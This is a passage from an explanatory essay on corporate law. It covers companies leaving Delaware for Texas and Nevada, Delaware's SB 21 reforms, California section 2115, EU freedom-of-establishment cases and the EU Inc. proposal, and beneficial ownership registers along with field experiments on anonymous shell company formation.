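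Musk therefore got his options from a Delaware court applying Delaware law, even though Tesla was by then a Texas corporation. Reincorporating changed the rules for Tesla's later decisions but did not move the existing dispute out of Delaware.

### The TripAdvisor decision

In 2023, the travel website TripAdvisor proposed a move from Delaware to Nevada. Its chairman, Gregory Maffei, had 43% of the votes in its parent company, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon*, and the defendants did not dispute for the purposes of the appeal that he controlled both companies. The move would have failed without the controlling shareholder's votes, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025). Other shareholders argued that he and the directors were using the company's charter to protect themselves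 from lawsuits.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster thought this was enough to require the entire fairness test. On February 4, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed him and applied the business judgment rule. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025) stresses that the shareholders had not alleged that the move would help the defendants avoid any existing or threatened lawsuit. Without such a lawsuit, the justices regarded Nevada's protection as too speculative to count as a special benefit.

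The distinction helps shareholders who want to stop a director from escaping a particular claim, but it does much less for those who object to weaker rules in general, because a board can move the company before anyone has a claim to bring. After this decision, Delaware's courts were unlikely to block an ordinary departure.

### What SB 21 changed

In March 2025, nine months before the decision in the Tesla appeal, Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which made it easier for controlling shareholders to do business with their own companies.

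Suppose Larkspur's founder holds 40% of its votes and sells the company a building for $100 million. Under earlier court decisions, the founder could be sure of avoiding the entire fairness test only if both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved the sale. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that either approval is now enough, except when the controlling shareholder is taking the company private. A committee that is formally independent but friendly to the founder can therefore clear the sale without a vote by the other shareholders.

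SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. According to *Is "DExit" real?* by Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers, a minority shareholder now counts as controlling only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have practical control. Musk's 21.9% would have fallen short, removing the main ground for the Tesla ruling. The bill also limited which company records shareholders can inspect, which they often need to find out whether they have a case.

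According to documents released by CNBC and cited in Husch Blackwell's *DEXIT*, Governor Matt Meyer's office worked on the bill with lawyers from Tesla and Meta. Critics called it the "Billionaire's Bill". Supporters said it made the law predictable again after rulings such as *In re Match Group*. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) says that ruling had extended the entire fairness test to more transactions with controlling shareholders.

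A shareholder of Clearway Energy soon challenged SB 21 in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. The bill covered past deals as well as future ones, unless someone had sued over them by February 17, 2025, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The shareholder argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from the Court of Chancery and destroyed existing claims.

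On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), the justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear these cases and that the legislature may limit what it awards, as it did when it let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. They also found that the legislature had clearly said it meant to include past deals. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Revised DGCL § 144* observes that the justices decided only these two questions, so later cases will have to settle how the rest of the section works.

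### What Texas and Nevada offered

Texas opened a specialist business court in September 2024. In its first year, the court received 192 cases and issued 42 written opinions. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 29, which wrote the business judgment rule into statute and let companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the stock, for bringing a derivative suit. At Exxon Mobil, which was worth about $565 billion when it moved to Texas, a 3% threshold would be about $17 billion of stock. Vanguard, its largest shareholder with about 9% of the votes, could meet that threshold, but an ordinary investor could not.

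The Texas law also excludes most emails and text messages from the records shareholders can obtain on request. Another 2025 act makes it harder for shareholders of Texas public companies to put proposals to a vote. Texas offered companies a way to prevent many of the suits that had made Delaware's courts important, rather than copying Delaware's law at a lower price, as Delaware had once done with New Jersey's.

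Nevada's liability rule for directors was already lenient. Hoggatt and her coauthors explain that Assembly Bill 239, passed in May 2025, added protection for controlling shareholders. Courts now presume that a controlling shareholder's deal with the company is fair if disinterested directors have approved it. Shareholders who think they received too little in a merger generally have to ask a court to value their shares rather than sue over the directors' conduct.

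Defenders of these laws argue that investors also benefit, because the company pays much of the cost of defending a weak lawsuit. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company that moved to Nevada, complained that Delaware's unclear rules encouraged law firms to test new theories of who counts as a controller. But a 3% threshold blocks small shareholders' strong suits as well as their weak ones, and the shareholder who challenged Musk's pay won at trial.

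Exxon Mobil moved its charter from New Jersey to Texas on July 1, 2026. Its predecessor, Standard Oil's New Jersey company, had kept its charter in New Jersey after the Seven Sisters Acts. Exxon Mobil said it moved because its headquarters were already in Texas. It had no controlling shareholder, and 71% of the vote supported the move, so a Texas charter evidently appeals to others besides founders who want protection from other investors.

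### Is there an exodus?

The press calls companies' departures from Delaware "DExit." The best comparable counts come from the consulting firm Analysis Group, which includes only public companies worth at least $250 million. Jetley and Mulford's article *DExit* reported the first results, and Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* extends them to July 1, 2026.

| Period | Left Delaware | Moved to Delaware |
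|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | 16 | 5 |
| July to December 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| January to June 2026 | 12 | 1 |

The figures for late 2025 are the total minus the other periods. Analysis Group's text gives five arrivals since January 2024, but a net loss of 27 companies from 33 departures implies six arrivals. The difference is probably NL Industries, which moved from New Jersey to Delaware in 2026.

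Departures averaged about five per half-year until the end of 2025, then rose to twelve in the first half of 2026. Some of the increase may be seasonal, because most companies hold annual meetings in spring and ten of the twelve moves took effect between April and June. But SB 21 did not stop companies from leaving. *DExit One Year Later*, a May 2026 review by Foley & Lardner, a law firm whose partners worked on the Texas legislation, reaches the same conclusion from a broader count of 49 proposals to leave between January 2024 and March 2026.

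Most of the early departures were companies with a dominant shareholder. One owner held at least a third of the votes in 10 of the 16 companies that left by mid-2025 and in 6 of the 12 that left in early 2026. David Baszucki held 61% of the votes at Roblox, enough to approve its move to Nevada by himself. Michael Dell had 78% of the votes at Dell, although Foley & Lardner treat its proposal, like Exxon's, as a sign that companies without a controlling shareholder are starting to move. FirstCash, a consumer finance company, and ArcBest, a trucking company, are better examples of such companies moving. Their largest shareholder was the fund manager BlackRock, with 11% of the votes at FirstCash and 15% at ArcBest, and shareholders approved the moves with 54% and 63% support.

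A running list on LexBlog of moves in 2026 covers companies and partnerships of any size. Of its 43 entries, 32 are departures from Delaware and 5 are arrivals. Sixteen of the departing companies chose Texas, where 11 of them already had their main offices. Thirteen chose Nevada, where none had its main office. Nevada is thus competing in the traditional way, for companies with no other reason to be there, while Texas is mostly gaining the charters of companies already based there.

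Archer Aviation, a California aircraft maker, failed to win shareholder approval for a move to Texas, even though votes in favor outnumbered votes against by more than five to one. The move needed a majority of all outstanding shares, but holders of only 31% voted in favor. Brokers held about 202 million shares whose owners had given no voting instructions. MercadoLibre, a Latin American online retailer, withdrew its plan to move to Texas after Delaware passed SB 21.

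Delaware's share of initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell stock to the public, depends heavily on which companies are counted. In *DExit*, Jenkins (2026) reports data from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that put Delaware's share at over 80% from 2022 to 2024 and just under 62% in 2025, when Nevada had nearly 17% and Texas just under 4%. Analysis Group, which leaves out companies worth less than $250 million, puts Delaware's share at 77% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026. If the Houlihan Lokey figures include smaller companies, Delaware's losses in 2025 were probably concentrated among them. Measured by market value, Delaware's share in early 2026 was only 7%, because SpaceX went public as a Texas company worth $1.77 trillion.

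However, *Reassessing "DExit"*, by Gerber, Carroll and Forsten, cites an analysis in which the number of new Delaware corporations rose by about 30% in 2025, while the national total was roughly flat. Most of these new Delaware corporations are private companies with few shareholders, and they have little reason to worry about a derivative suit over the chief executive's pay.

The reversal in the flow of large companies supports the view that Delaware faces an exodus. The nine largest that left were together worth about $1.16 trillion when they moved, and Tesla accounted for half of that. But the 33 companies that left are less than 1% of the 3,579 US-based listed companies above Analysis Group's size limit, though a somewhat larger share of those with Delaware charters. The loss to Delaware's treasury has been small so far. Even if all 33 had paid the top franchise tax of $250,000, the state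 would have lost about $8 million a year, less than half of 1% of what it collects in annual taxes from companies. Private companies supply about two-thirds of its franchise revenue, according to Foley & Lardner.

### Does the charter state affect a company's value?

If Delaware law makes companies more valuable, investors should worry when companies leave. In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines found that between 1981 and 1996, listed Delaware companies had a higher Tobin's Q than similar companies incorporated elsewhere. Tobin's Q is the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Kahan and Kamar took his results to mean that the choice of charter state affects a company's value by several percentage points.

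In *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (2002), Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell replied that the finding was not robust and did not establish a cause, since better-run companies might simply prefer Delaware. They also cited research on companies' choices suggesting that states with more laws against hostile takeovers did better at attracting charters. Such laws protect managers, so this was evidence against Winter's view that competition favors rules investors want. Guhan Subramanian repeated the comparison with later data in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) and found a premium only among small companies, and only until 1996.

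In *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies with Nevada charters were 30% to 40% more likely than others to have to correct their published financial results. Nevada's weak liability rules may have made managers careless, or may have attracted managers who already were. Barzuza and Smith favor the second explanation. If they are right, moving to Nevada would not necessarily make a well-run company worse, but investors would have reason to ask why it wanted to move.

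These studies are of limited use for understanding the recent moves. The companies that left in 2024 and later are much larger than the ones that showed a Delaware premium, and the laws of all three states have changed. Share prices around the announcements are also hard to interpret. For example, Tesla's shareholders voted on the Texas charter and Musk's pay at the same meeting, so a change in the price could reflect either vote. Other companies gave several reasons for moving, including lower liability, clearer rules and lower fees.

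### The companies that stayed

Competition also affects companies that stay in Delaware. Thirty-three companies left, but SB 21 changed the rules for every Delaware corporation, including those whose managers had never considered leaving. Shareholders in these companies lost some power to challenge a controlling shareholder, and they had no vote on the change. When a company reincorporates, its shareholders at least receive a proxy statement comparing the two states' laws, and they can sometimes defeat the proposal, as Archer's shareholders did by not voting.

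Rivals can therefore change Delaware law even if they attract few companies. Delaware passed SB 21 less than fourteen months after the Tesla ruling. By mid-2025 it had lost 16 large companies and very little tax revenue, but lawmakers seem to have feared larger losses because so much of the state's budget comes from charters. No one can say how many companies would have left without the bill. MercadoLibre's withdrawal is a single case, and departures later rose anyway. Foley & Lardner argue that SB 21 left two of the companies' complaints unresolved, the cost of the franchise tax and the fees that encourage lawyers to sue. Delaware may come under pressure to change those as well.

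Kahan and Kamar's claim now looks half right. Texas and Nevada are plainly trying to attract public companies, which the two professors did not see in 2002. But they were right that the fees offer little reward. TripAdvisor had paid Delaware about $250,000 a year and expected to pay Nevada $1,725, so a thousand such companies would bring Nevada less than $2 million. LoPucki's explanation that most states join in to show they are friendly to business fits better here.

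The recent laws fit less well with another of Kahan and Kamar's arguments. They expected non-competing states to favor managers, and thought that Delaware would protect shareholders better if it had real rivals. Texas and Nevada have now become real rivals by making it harder for shareholders to sue, and Delaware responded by making it harder too. Investors may eventually prefer these changes, particularly if they reduce wasteful litigation, but so far managers and controlling shareholders have pushed hardest for them.

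Almost all of this evidence concerns disputes between investors and the people who run companies. None of the three states' new laws changed what a Texas or California regulator can require of a factory, or what Delaware records about a company's owners. The public may still lose some information, because shareholder suits expose documents and testimony that would otherwise stay private. The Tesla trial showed in detail how a board had set the largest pay award in the history of public markets. An investor in a Texas company with a 3% ownership threshold for suing would find it much harder to bring such a case.

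The move to Texas could also strengthen public oversight in one respect, because the employees and neighbors of a company headquartered there can vote for the legislators who write its company law. Delaware's voters elect the legislators who write the law for companies that mostly operate elsewhere. Texas legislators have so far used their authority to protect directors. If they later imposed a burdensome requirement on directors for the public's benefit, such as naming a company's real owners, the companies could convert to Nevada law by another shareholder vote.

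## California and the European Union: applying local company law to outside companies

A few host states apply some of their own company law to outside companies that operate mainly in their territory. Japan bars a foreign company with its head office there from doing business continuously, according to LoPucki, and India applies its Companies Act to foreign companies that are at least half Indian-owned. California and several European countries have made the best-known attempts, but courts have limited both.

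### Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code

California adopted section 2115 in the 1970s for corporations that are chartered elsewhere but have most of their business and shareholders in California. FindLaw's text of the section, current to January 2026, sets two tests. First, the average of the percentages of a corporation's property, payroll and sales that are in California must exceed 50%. Second, people with California addresses must hold more than half of its voting shares.

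Larkspur, the imaginary software company, passes the first test because all its staff and customers are in California. It passes the second only if shareholders in California hold most of its votes. If a New York venture fund bought 51% of the shares, section 2115 would stop applying after a delay, even though the business had not changed.

A corporation that meets both tests must follow California's rules on electing directors, their duty of care, mergers, dividends and the inspection of records, "to the exclusion" of its charter state's law. One of these rules is cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. If Larkspur elects five directors at once, anyone with slightly more than a sixth of the votes can guarantee themselves one seat, whereas under Delaware's default rule a holder of 51% chooses all five directors.

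The section exempts corporations listed on the New York Stock Exchange or the main Nasdaq markets, so it doesn't affect a company like Roblox. It doesn't cover LLCs either, and California's separate LLC statute leaves their internal affairs to the state that chartered them. The section therefore applies to private corporations with mostly Californian owners.

### VantagePoint v. Examen

Delaware and California law conflicted in *Vantagepoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2005. Examen, a Delaware corporation, had agreed to merge with a subsidiary of the publisher Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, tried to block the deal. Its shares carried 13.5% of Examen's votes but made up 83% of one class of stock. Delaware law counted all the votes together, so VantagePoint could not stop the merger. California law required each class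 to approve it separately, which would have given VantagePoint a veto.

Examen sued in Delaware on March 3, 2005, and VantagePoint sued in California five days later. The California judge paused that case until Delaware ruled. The merger closed on April 5, and a month later the Delaware Supreme Court held that only Delaware law governed the vote. It reasoned that a corporation's property, sales and shareholders can shift from year to year, so under section 2115 its directors might not know which state's rules would apply next. It also held that the US Constitution requires courts to apply the charter state's law to internal affairs except in the rarest situations.

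If the justices were right about the Constitution, California could not enforce section 2115 in a dispute like this even in its own courts. But California's courts do not have to follow Delaware's reading of the Constitution, and the US Supreme Court has never ruled on the section. In 1982 a California appeals court made a Utah corporation use cumulative voting. Another panel of the same court questioned that decision in 2003. According to an open casebook that reprints the Delaware Supreme Court's *VantagePoint v. Examen Inc* (2005), section 2115 "remains a live issue", especially before a California court.

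A similar dispute over company records shows how much the choice of court can matter. California gives shareholders a right to inspect the books of any corporation with its main office in the state. Daniel Grove, a shareholder and former employee of the e-cigarette maker Juul, asked to inspect its books under this law to value his stock and look for wrongdoing, according to Justia's *Grove v. Juul Labs, Inc*. Juul, which had its headquarters in San Francisco but a Delaware charter, asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to step in. Business Law Today's *Delaware versus California and Choice of Law* reports that the judge held that Delaware law governed inspection despite the California statute.

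A California appeals court has since declined to decide whether inspection is an internal affair, according to Mondaq's *Professor Bainbridge will need to wait a bit longer for the answer*. But in a case described in AALRR's *Can a Delaware forum selection clause strip California shareholders of their inspection*, a California court refused to enforce a bylaw that would have sent an inspection claim to Delaware, reasoning that California residents cannot waive these rights. California law therefore still applies to some extent if the dispute stays in California, which is why companies hurry to file in Delaware first and adopt bylaws that send disputes to Delaware courts.

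### The real seat doctrine

Several European countries, including Germany, went much further than California. Under the real seat doctrine, a company must incorporate in the country where it has its central administration, and that country's law governs it. If a business run from Munich incorporated in London, German courts would treat it as unincorporated, and its owners could lose their limited liability. Britain and the Netherlands instead followed the incorporation theory, under which, as under the American rule, only the place of registration determines which law applies.

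The real seat doctrine discouraged charter shopping more effectively than section 2115 because it removed the main benefit of the foreign charter. It also left company law to the country where most of a company's workers and creditors are. But the EU's treaties give companies formed in one member state freedom of establishment, the right to set up in another. In four cases between 1999 and 2017, the European Court of Justice decided how far that right protects a company whose only link to its charter state is the charter.

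**Centros (1999).** Tony and Marianne Bryde, a Danish couple living in Denmark, formed an English private company, Centros, with £100 of capital. It never traded in Britain. They then asked Denmark to register a branch, through which Centros would do all its business. Danish private companies needed 200,000 kroner (about €27,000) of capital. The authorities refused to register the branch because they saw it as a way around that rule.

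The Court ruled for Centros, holding that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse. Denmark argued that refusing to register the branch protected creditors, but it would have registered the branch if Centros had also traded in Britain, and Danish creditors would have been no safer then. The Court left member states free to act against fraud in individual cases, including fraud by owners who use a foreign company to evade their debts.

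**Überseering (2002).** Centros left open whether the real seat doctrine could survive, because Denmark did not follow that doctrine. The question arose in Germany when a Dutch company, Überseering, sued a German builder over faulty paintwork at a garage and motel in Düsseldorf. Two Germans living in Düsseldorf had bought all of Überseering's shares, and the German courts found that the company's administration had then moved to the city. Because Überseering had not reincorporated in Germany, the courts held that it had no legal capacity and could not sue.

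The Court required Germany to recognize Überseering as a Dutch company. It accepted that protecting creditors, employees, minority shareholders or the tax authorities might justify some restrictions on foreign companies, but it did not accept that this could justify refusing to recognize that a company exists.

**Inspire Art (2003).** The Netherlands accepted foreign companies but had a special statute for those that did all or nearly all their business there. The statute would have required Inspire Art, an English company that sold art from Amsterdam, to call itself "formally foreign" on its documents and hold the same €18,000 minimum capital as a Dutch company. Until it met both requirements, its directors would have been personally liable alongside the company.

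The Court rejected the capital rule and the liability attached to it. It also rejected the label, because an EU directive already listed what a branch of a company from another member state had to disclose, and the Netherlands could not add to the list.

**Polbud (2017).** The first three cases concerned companies entering a host state. Polbud, a Polish construction company, wanted to leave Poland by exchanging its Polish charter for one from Luxembourg. Poland refused to remove it from the register until it had liquidated, that is, wound up its business and paid its creditors. The Court held that a company may convert to another state's charter even if it moves none of its business there, provided it meets that state's conditions for incorporation. The Court reasoned that requiring every departing company to liquidate presumed that they were all abusing the system, and that Poland could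 have protected creditors with a milder measure, such as a bank guarantee.

LoPucki concluded from Centros that an EU business can incorporate anywhere in the Union "and be bound only by the entity law of its place of incorporation". This is broadly right for company law, but host states kept more power than it suggests. In Kornhaas (2015), the Court let Germany hold the director of an English company run from Germany liable for payments she had made after it became insolvent. The liability rule was part of German insolvency law, which applied because the company had its main business interests in Germany. A host state could therefore protect creditors through a rule tied to the location of the business, even where it could not impose its own company law.

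### British companies on the continent

In a 2008 article, Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner measured how entrepreneurs responded to the first three cases. They searched British registration records for private companies whose directors lived elsewhere in the EU and found more than 67,000 formed between 2003 and 2006, over 41,000 of them from Germany. The numbers rose most in countries where forming a local company was expensive. A German private company, the GmbH, needed €25,000 of capital, while a British one could start with £1 and a small filing fee.

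Several countries then cut their own minimum capital requirements, as France had already done in 2003 when it dropped its €7,500 minimum. In 2008 Germany introduced a junior version of the GmbH that can start with €1 but must save a quarter of each year's profit until its capital reaches €25,000. The Netherlands abolished its €18,000 minimum in 2012. Denmark introduced a one-krone company in 2014 and abolished it five years later, after problems with fraud and unpaid taxes.

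These reforms resemble Delaware's response to Texas and Nevada, except that Britain had not been competing for companies. It charged no franchise tax and earned almost nothing from English companies set up by Germans. The effect of the German reform is uncertain. Wolf-Georg Ringe found in a 2013 study that the number of new British companies from Germany peaked in 2006, two years before the cheaper German form existed. The number from Austria also fell, though Austria had not changed its law. Some founders had probably discovered that banks and suppliers distrusted an English company with £1 of capital, or that filing accounts in English was a nuisance.

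Brexit ended the protection these companies had relied on. From January 2021, an English company run from Germany no longer had freedom of establishment, and the real seat doctrine applied to it again. The German government had estimated that there were 8,000 to 10,000 such companies. In August 2021 a Munich appeals court held that Germany should treat them as partnerships or, if they had one owner, as sole traders. Owners who had changed nothing about their companies thus became personally liable for business debts.

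Germany had offered a way out in 2019 by letting British companies merge into German partnerships. Owners could also transfer the business to a new German company. British companies kept their status in countries that follow the incorporation theory, such as Ireland and the Netherlands.

### What the 2019 directive checks

Polbud established that companies could leave, but each country still had its own procedure. The EU's 2019 directive on cross-border conversions, mergers and divisions, which member states had to apply from January 2023, created a common procedure and added a check for abuse. Before a company can convert, it needs a certificate from the country it is leaving. A court, notary or other authority there must refuse the certificate if it finds that the conversion is meant to evade EU or national law for abusive or fraudulent purposes, or that it serves criminal purposes.

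The authority normally has three months to decide and can take three more if it has serious doubts. It may consider where the company's employees, tax residence and management are. A company that is moving real activity to its new home can get a certificate more easily, but the authority can't refuse one merely because the company is moving only its legal home.

The directive also protects people a conversion might harm. Shareholders who vote against the move can sell their shares to the company for cash, and creditors can ask for safeguards. For two years after the conversion, existing creditors can still sue the company in the country it left. Workers with seats on the board also keep some protection.

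A Delaware company that moves to Nevada faces no such test. But the European check applies only when an existing company changes its charter. The Brydes formed their company in England from the start, so they would not have needed a certificate. Founders can still avoid the check by choosing a foreign charter when they form the company.

### EU Inc., the proposed EU-wide company

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in March, would create an optional company form called EU Inc. People also call it the 28th regime, because it would exist alongside the company laws of the 27 member states. A founder could form an EU Inc. online within 48 hours, for less than €100 and with no minimum capital.

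The companies would still register in a member state, whose law would fill any gaps in the regulation. EAPIL's *The Proposed Regulation for an EU Inc. Corporate Legal Framework* (2026) observes that this links a company to its place of registration rather than its real seat. The draft does not require a company to register where it does business. Duval (2026), in *EU Inc. Opens the Door to a European Delaware*, expects member states to compete for registrations by weakening tax rules and workers' rights, and fears that criminals will use the form for shell companies. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) opposes any rule that a company must have its registration and its main place of business in the same country, arguing that this would violate freedom of establishment.

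On October 23, 2026, the member states' governments adopted a negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). The position keeps cheap online registration but drops a proposed central register, as EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026) reports. It would also let a member state refuse registration under its own anti-money-laundering rules. Host states could require employee representation on company boards, which the Court's rulings had made hard to do. Employees elect up to half of the supervisory board in large German companies, and Germany could require the same of an EU Inc. registered elsewhere if it had large operations in Germany.

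Enriques, Nigro and Tröger (2026) complain in *Brussels should withdraw EU Inc before it goes off* that changes like these would produce "27 regimes wearing the same badge". They also doubt that the regulation is lawful, because the Commission relies on a treaty article that allows adoption by a qualified majority, whereas every earlier European company form needed unanimity. They warn that if the Court annulled the regulation, companies formed under it could become partnerships or sole traders, much as the British companies in Germany did. The Council's legal service has raised the same doubt about the treaty article.

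EU Inc. is still a proposal. The European Parliament's lead negotiator wants to bar EU Inc. companies from listing on a stock exchange, and Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reports that the obstacles make adoption in 2026 difficult.

### Disclosure as a condition of doing business

LoPucki thinks host-state rules of this kind would do little to restrain a company controlled by software. If a Delaware corporation operated only in California, section 2115 could change how its shareholders vote and elect directors. But if a software-controlled company had shareholders and directors, they would be nominees following the software's instructions, so their rights against one another would hardly matter. Delaware law would still determine what the company had to reveal about the people behind it. The same objection applies to an ordinary company whose hidden owner controls everyone named in its records.

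He is mostly right about section 2115. The main exception is the section's limits on dividends, which also protect creditors. A corporation that can't cover its debts may not pay cash out to its owners, and this restriction matters whether a person or a program makes the decision. European minimum capital rules had a similar aim, but they protected creditors poorly because a company could spend the capital soon after it registered.

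He also doubts that the real seat doctrine would keep such a company out of Germany, because a 1954 treaty with the United States probably gives Delaware companies much the same rights as EU companies. If so, a Delaware company run from Munich can keep its limited liability, even though an English company run from there has lost it.

But a host state could ask for different information instead of trying to change how the company runs itself. California could require every outside company that registers to do business there to name the people who control it and keep that information current. LoPucki's point that companies can take their charters from the least regulated place is a strong objection to disclosure rules that only charter states impose, but a much weaker one to rules that host states impose. Moving its charter to Nevada would not exempt Larkspur from California's requirement,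 which it could avoid only by giving up its Californian business.

The legal case for such a rule is also stronger than the case for section 2115. A company can report its controllers to California and still obey Delaware law, whereas Examen could not count the votes on one merger under both states' laws. Because the report would go to the state, it would not change the rights that shareholders and directors have against each other. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a due process challenge to a demanding condition on outside companies, a Pennsylvania law under which those that register in the state can be sued there over any claim. The Court did not decide whether the law interfered with interstate commerce, the main limit on such conditions, and a disclosure rule would face the same question.

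Legislators have tried versions of this idea. The California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 738* (2023) would have linked the certificate that outside companies need to operate in the state to the federal law on reporting owners, but the bill died in February 2024. New York passed a law in 2023 covering LLCs that register to do business there, but it now applies only to those formed outside the United States. Since 2022, Britain has required foreign companies that own land there to register their beneficial owners. Companies that do not comply normally cannot sell or mortgage the land. However, trusts and nominees still conceal many owners.

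EU countries have less freedom to do this on their own. After Inspire Art, a member state cannot simply add to what a company from another member state must disclose about its branch. But the EU can set common rules, and since a 2015 directive it has required member states to collect ownership information. The draft EU Inc. regulation would also stop host states from requiring a local representative or physical presence, according to BusinessEurope.

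A disclosure rule would work best against companies with something to lose in the host state, such as a warehouse, a bank account or a license. An online business that sells to Californians from elsewhere may not need to register there, because states generally can't require registration from companies engaged only in interstate commerce. A company that does register could name a nominee instead of its real owner. California could punish a false answer by closing the company's operations in the state, but it would first have to detect it. LoPucki notes that verifying an owner means comparing identity documents with the issuer's records, and that privacy laws and national borders would restrict investigators.

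## Anonymous companies and the US ownership register

Police who look up a company in a public register often find only the names of people who work for someone else. They want the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, directly or through other companies. The usual definition comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. This definition covers the "natural person(s) who ultimately owns or controls" a company, and any person for whom someone else carries out a transaction. A parent company isn't a natural person, so it can't be a beneficial owner under this definition.

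### Why the public record stops short

LoPucki describes ordinary business practices that keep beneficial owners out of the record. Corporate service providers form companies for customers. They sign the papers, supply an address and can provide nominee directors and shareholders, so the state may never deal with the customer. If the provider is a law firm, attorney-client privilege may protect what it knows. Some providers form companies in advance and sell them later as "shelf companies". US law does not require the seller to identify the buyer or keep a record of the sale. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 2009 that investigators sometimes trace a company to an agent who sold it long ago and does not know who bought it.

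Owners can also put other companies between themselves and the one that does business. Suppose police in California suspect Larkspur of laundering money. A woman named Nora controls it through two foreign companies, Heron and Plover. Heron owns Larkspur, Plover owns Heron, and a nominee holds Plover's shares for Nora.

| Register | What it shows | What the police learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware (Larkspur) | A filing agent, an address and one director | The director is a nominee, and the state has no record of Heron |
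| Country B (Heron) | Plover is the only shareholder | The owner is another company, in another country |
| Country A (Plover) | The nominee is the only shareholder | A person's name, but not Nora's |

Every entry in these registers is accurate, but none mentions Nora. Just to identify the nominee, the police need to learn that Heron exists and then get formal help from two foreign governments. If either country doesn't record shareholders, the police can't trace the ownership any further through records. They have a better chance if they reach the nominee in person. Investigators interviewed for *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 World Bank study that LoPucki cites, said that front men who aren't professionals usually confess when the police come for them.

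A beneficial ownership register requires Larkspur itself to name the person at the top of the chain. The police then need one search instead of three, and if Larkspur names someone else, it has made a false statement to the government. LoPucki thinks a continuing duty like this is the only way to ensure that accurate information exists. But it can still be hard to say who controls a company. Nora might own no shares in any of the three companies but control them through a relative who votes as she asks, or through a bank that holds the shares under a contract with her.

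### What Delaware collects

Anyone who forms a Delaware corporation must give the state the name and mailing address of an incorporator, the person or firm that files the papers. The incorporator can be from anywhere and need not know who the real customer is. The filing must also name a registered agent, who receives lawsuits on the corporation's behalf and may do the same for thousands of others. The corporation gives the agent, but not the state, the name of a human contact, who can also be a nominee. A corporation probably has to keep a list of its shareholders, but only its shareholders and directors have a right to inspect it.

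Each year, the corporation reports its main place of business and at least one director. The director must be human but doesn't have to own anything. LoPucki tested this rule with BA 230 Corporation, which had no directors. He filed its 2016 report online without naming a director. Delaware accepted the payment and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. LLCs don't have to file this report.

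LoPucki thinks charter competition explains these rules. International bodies want governments to identify owners, but many charter buyers want to stay hidden, so governments only appear to collect useful information. This may be true of Delaware, but places that don't sell charters also had weak registers. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman observed in 2012 that company registries mostly just store a few documents. They knew of only one registry in the world, Jersey's, that held information on beneficial owners.

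### The shell company experiments

International standards left the job of identifying owners largely to corporate service providers, who are supposed to obtain proof of each customer's identity. To test whether they did, the political scientist Jason Sharman posed as a customer and asked 54 providers in 22 countries for companies and bank accounts without offering certified proof of who he was. He described the test in *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (2010) and a 2011 article. According to LoPucki's summary, 45 providers gave valid replies, and 17 of these (38%) would form a company without independent confirmation of his identity.

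Sharman then formed two companies, one in the Seychelles and one in Nevada. The Nevada company's formation documents did not mention him. One of the five largest US banks opened an account for it after receiving an uncertified scan of his driver's license, which showed an old address.

The sample was too small to compare countries or types of customers, so Sharman ran a much larger experiment with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson. Findley and colleagues report sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. (An article by Shima Baradaran and the same three researchers gives 7,462 emails and 181 countries.) The researchers invented 21 consultants, who each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. They contacted each provider twice, at least three months apart.

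The team assigned different versions of the email at random, as in a drug trial. The "placebo" version came from a low-risk customer. Other versions described a customer from a corrupt country who worked in government procurement, or one with possible links to terrorism. Some mentioned the international rules, penalties for breaking them, or the US tax authorities. Others offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the provider demanded certified government photo identification.

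Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. The responses to the different versions were also discouraging:

- Fewer providers replied to the customer with the corruption risk, but those that did were less likely than in the placebo group to demand certified documents.
- Emails suggesting terrorism or mentioning the tax authorities brought fewer offers of anonymous companies, but they also brought fewer demands for proper identification, according to AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary on the website of the American Journal of Political Science. Both can fall together if more providers ignore the email.
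- Mentioning the rules had no significant effect overall.
- Offering to pay extra sharply reduced demands for certified documents.

Surprisingly, an untraceable company was about three times as hard to obtain in a tax haven as in a rich country, according to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by a network of political scientists. Providers in developing countries also followed the rules at least as well as those in rich ones. LoPucki, citing Baradaran's article, reports that US providers had the lowest compliance of all, and that Delaware's had the lowest in the United States. Using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) also found more compliance in tax havens, and found that firms there responded to mentions of international law.

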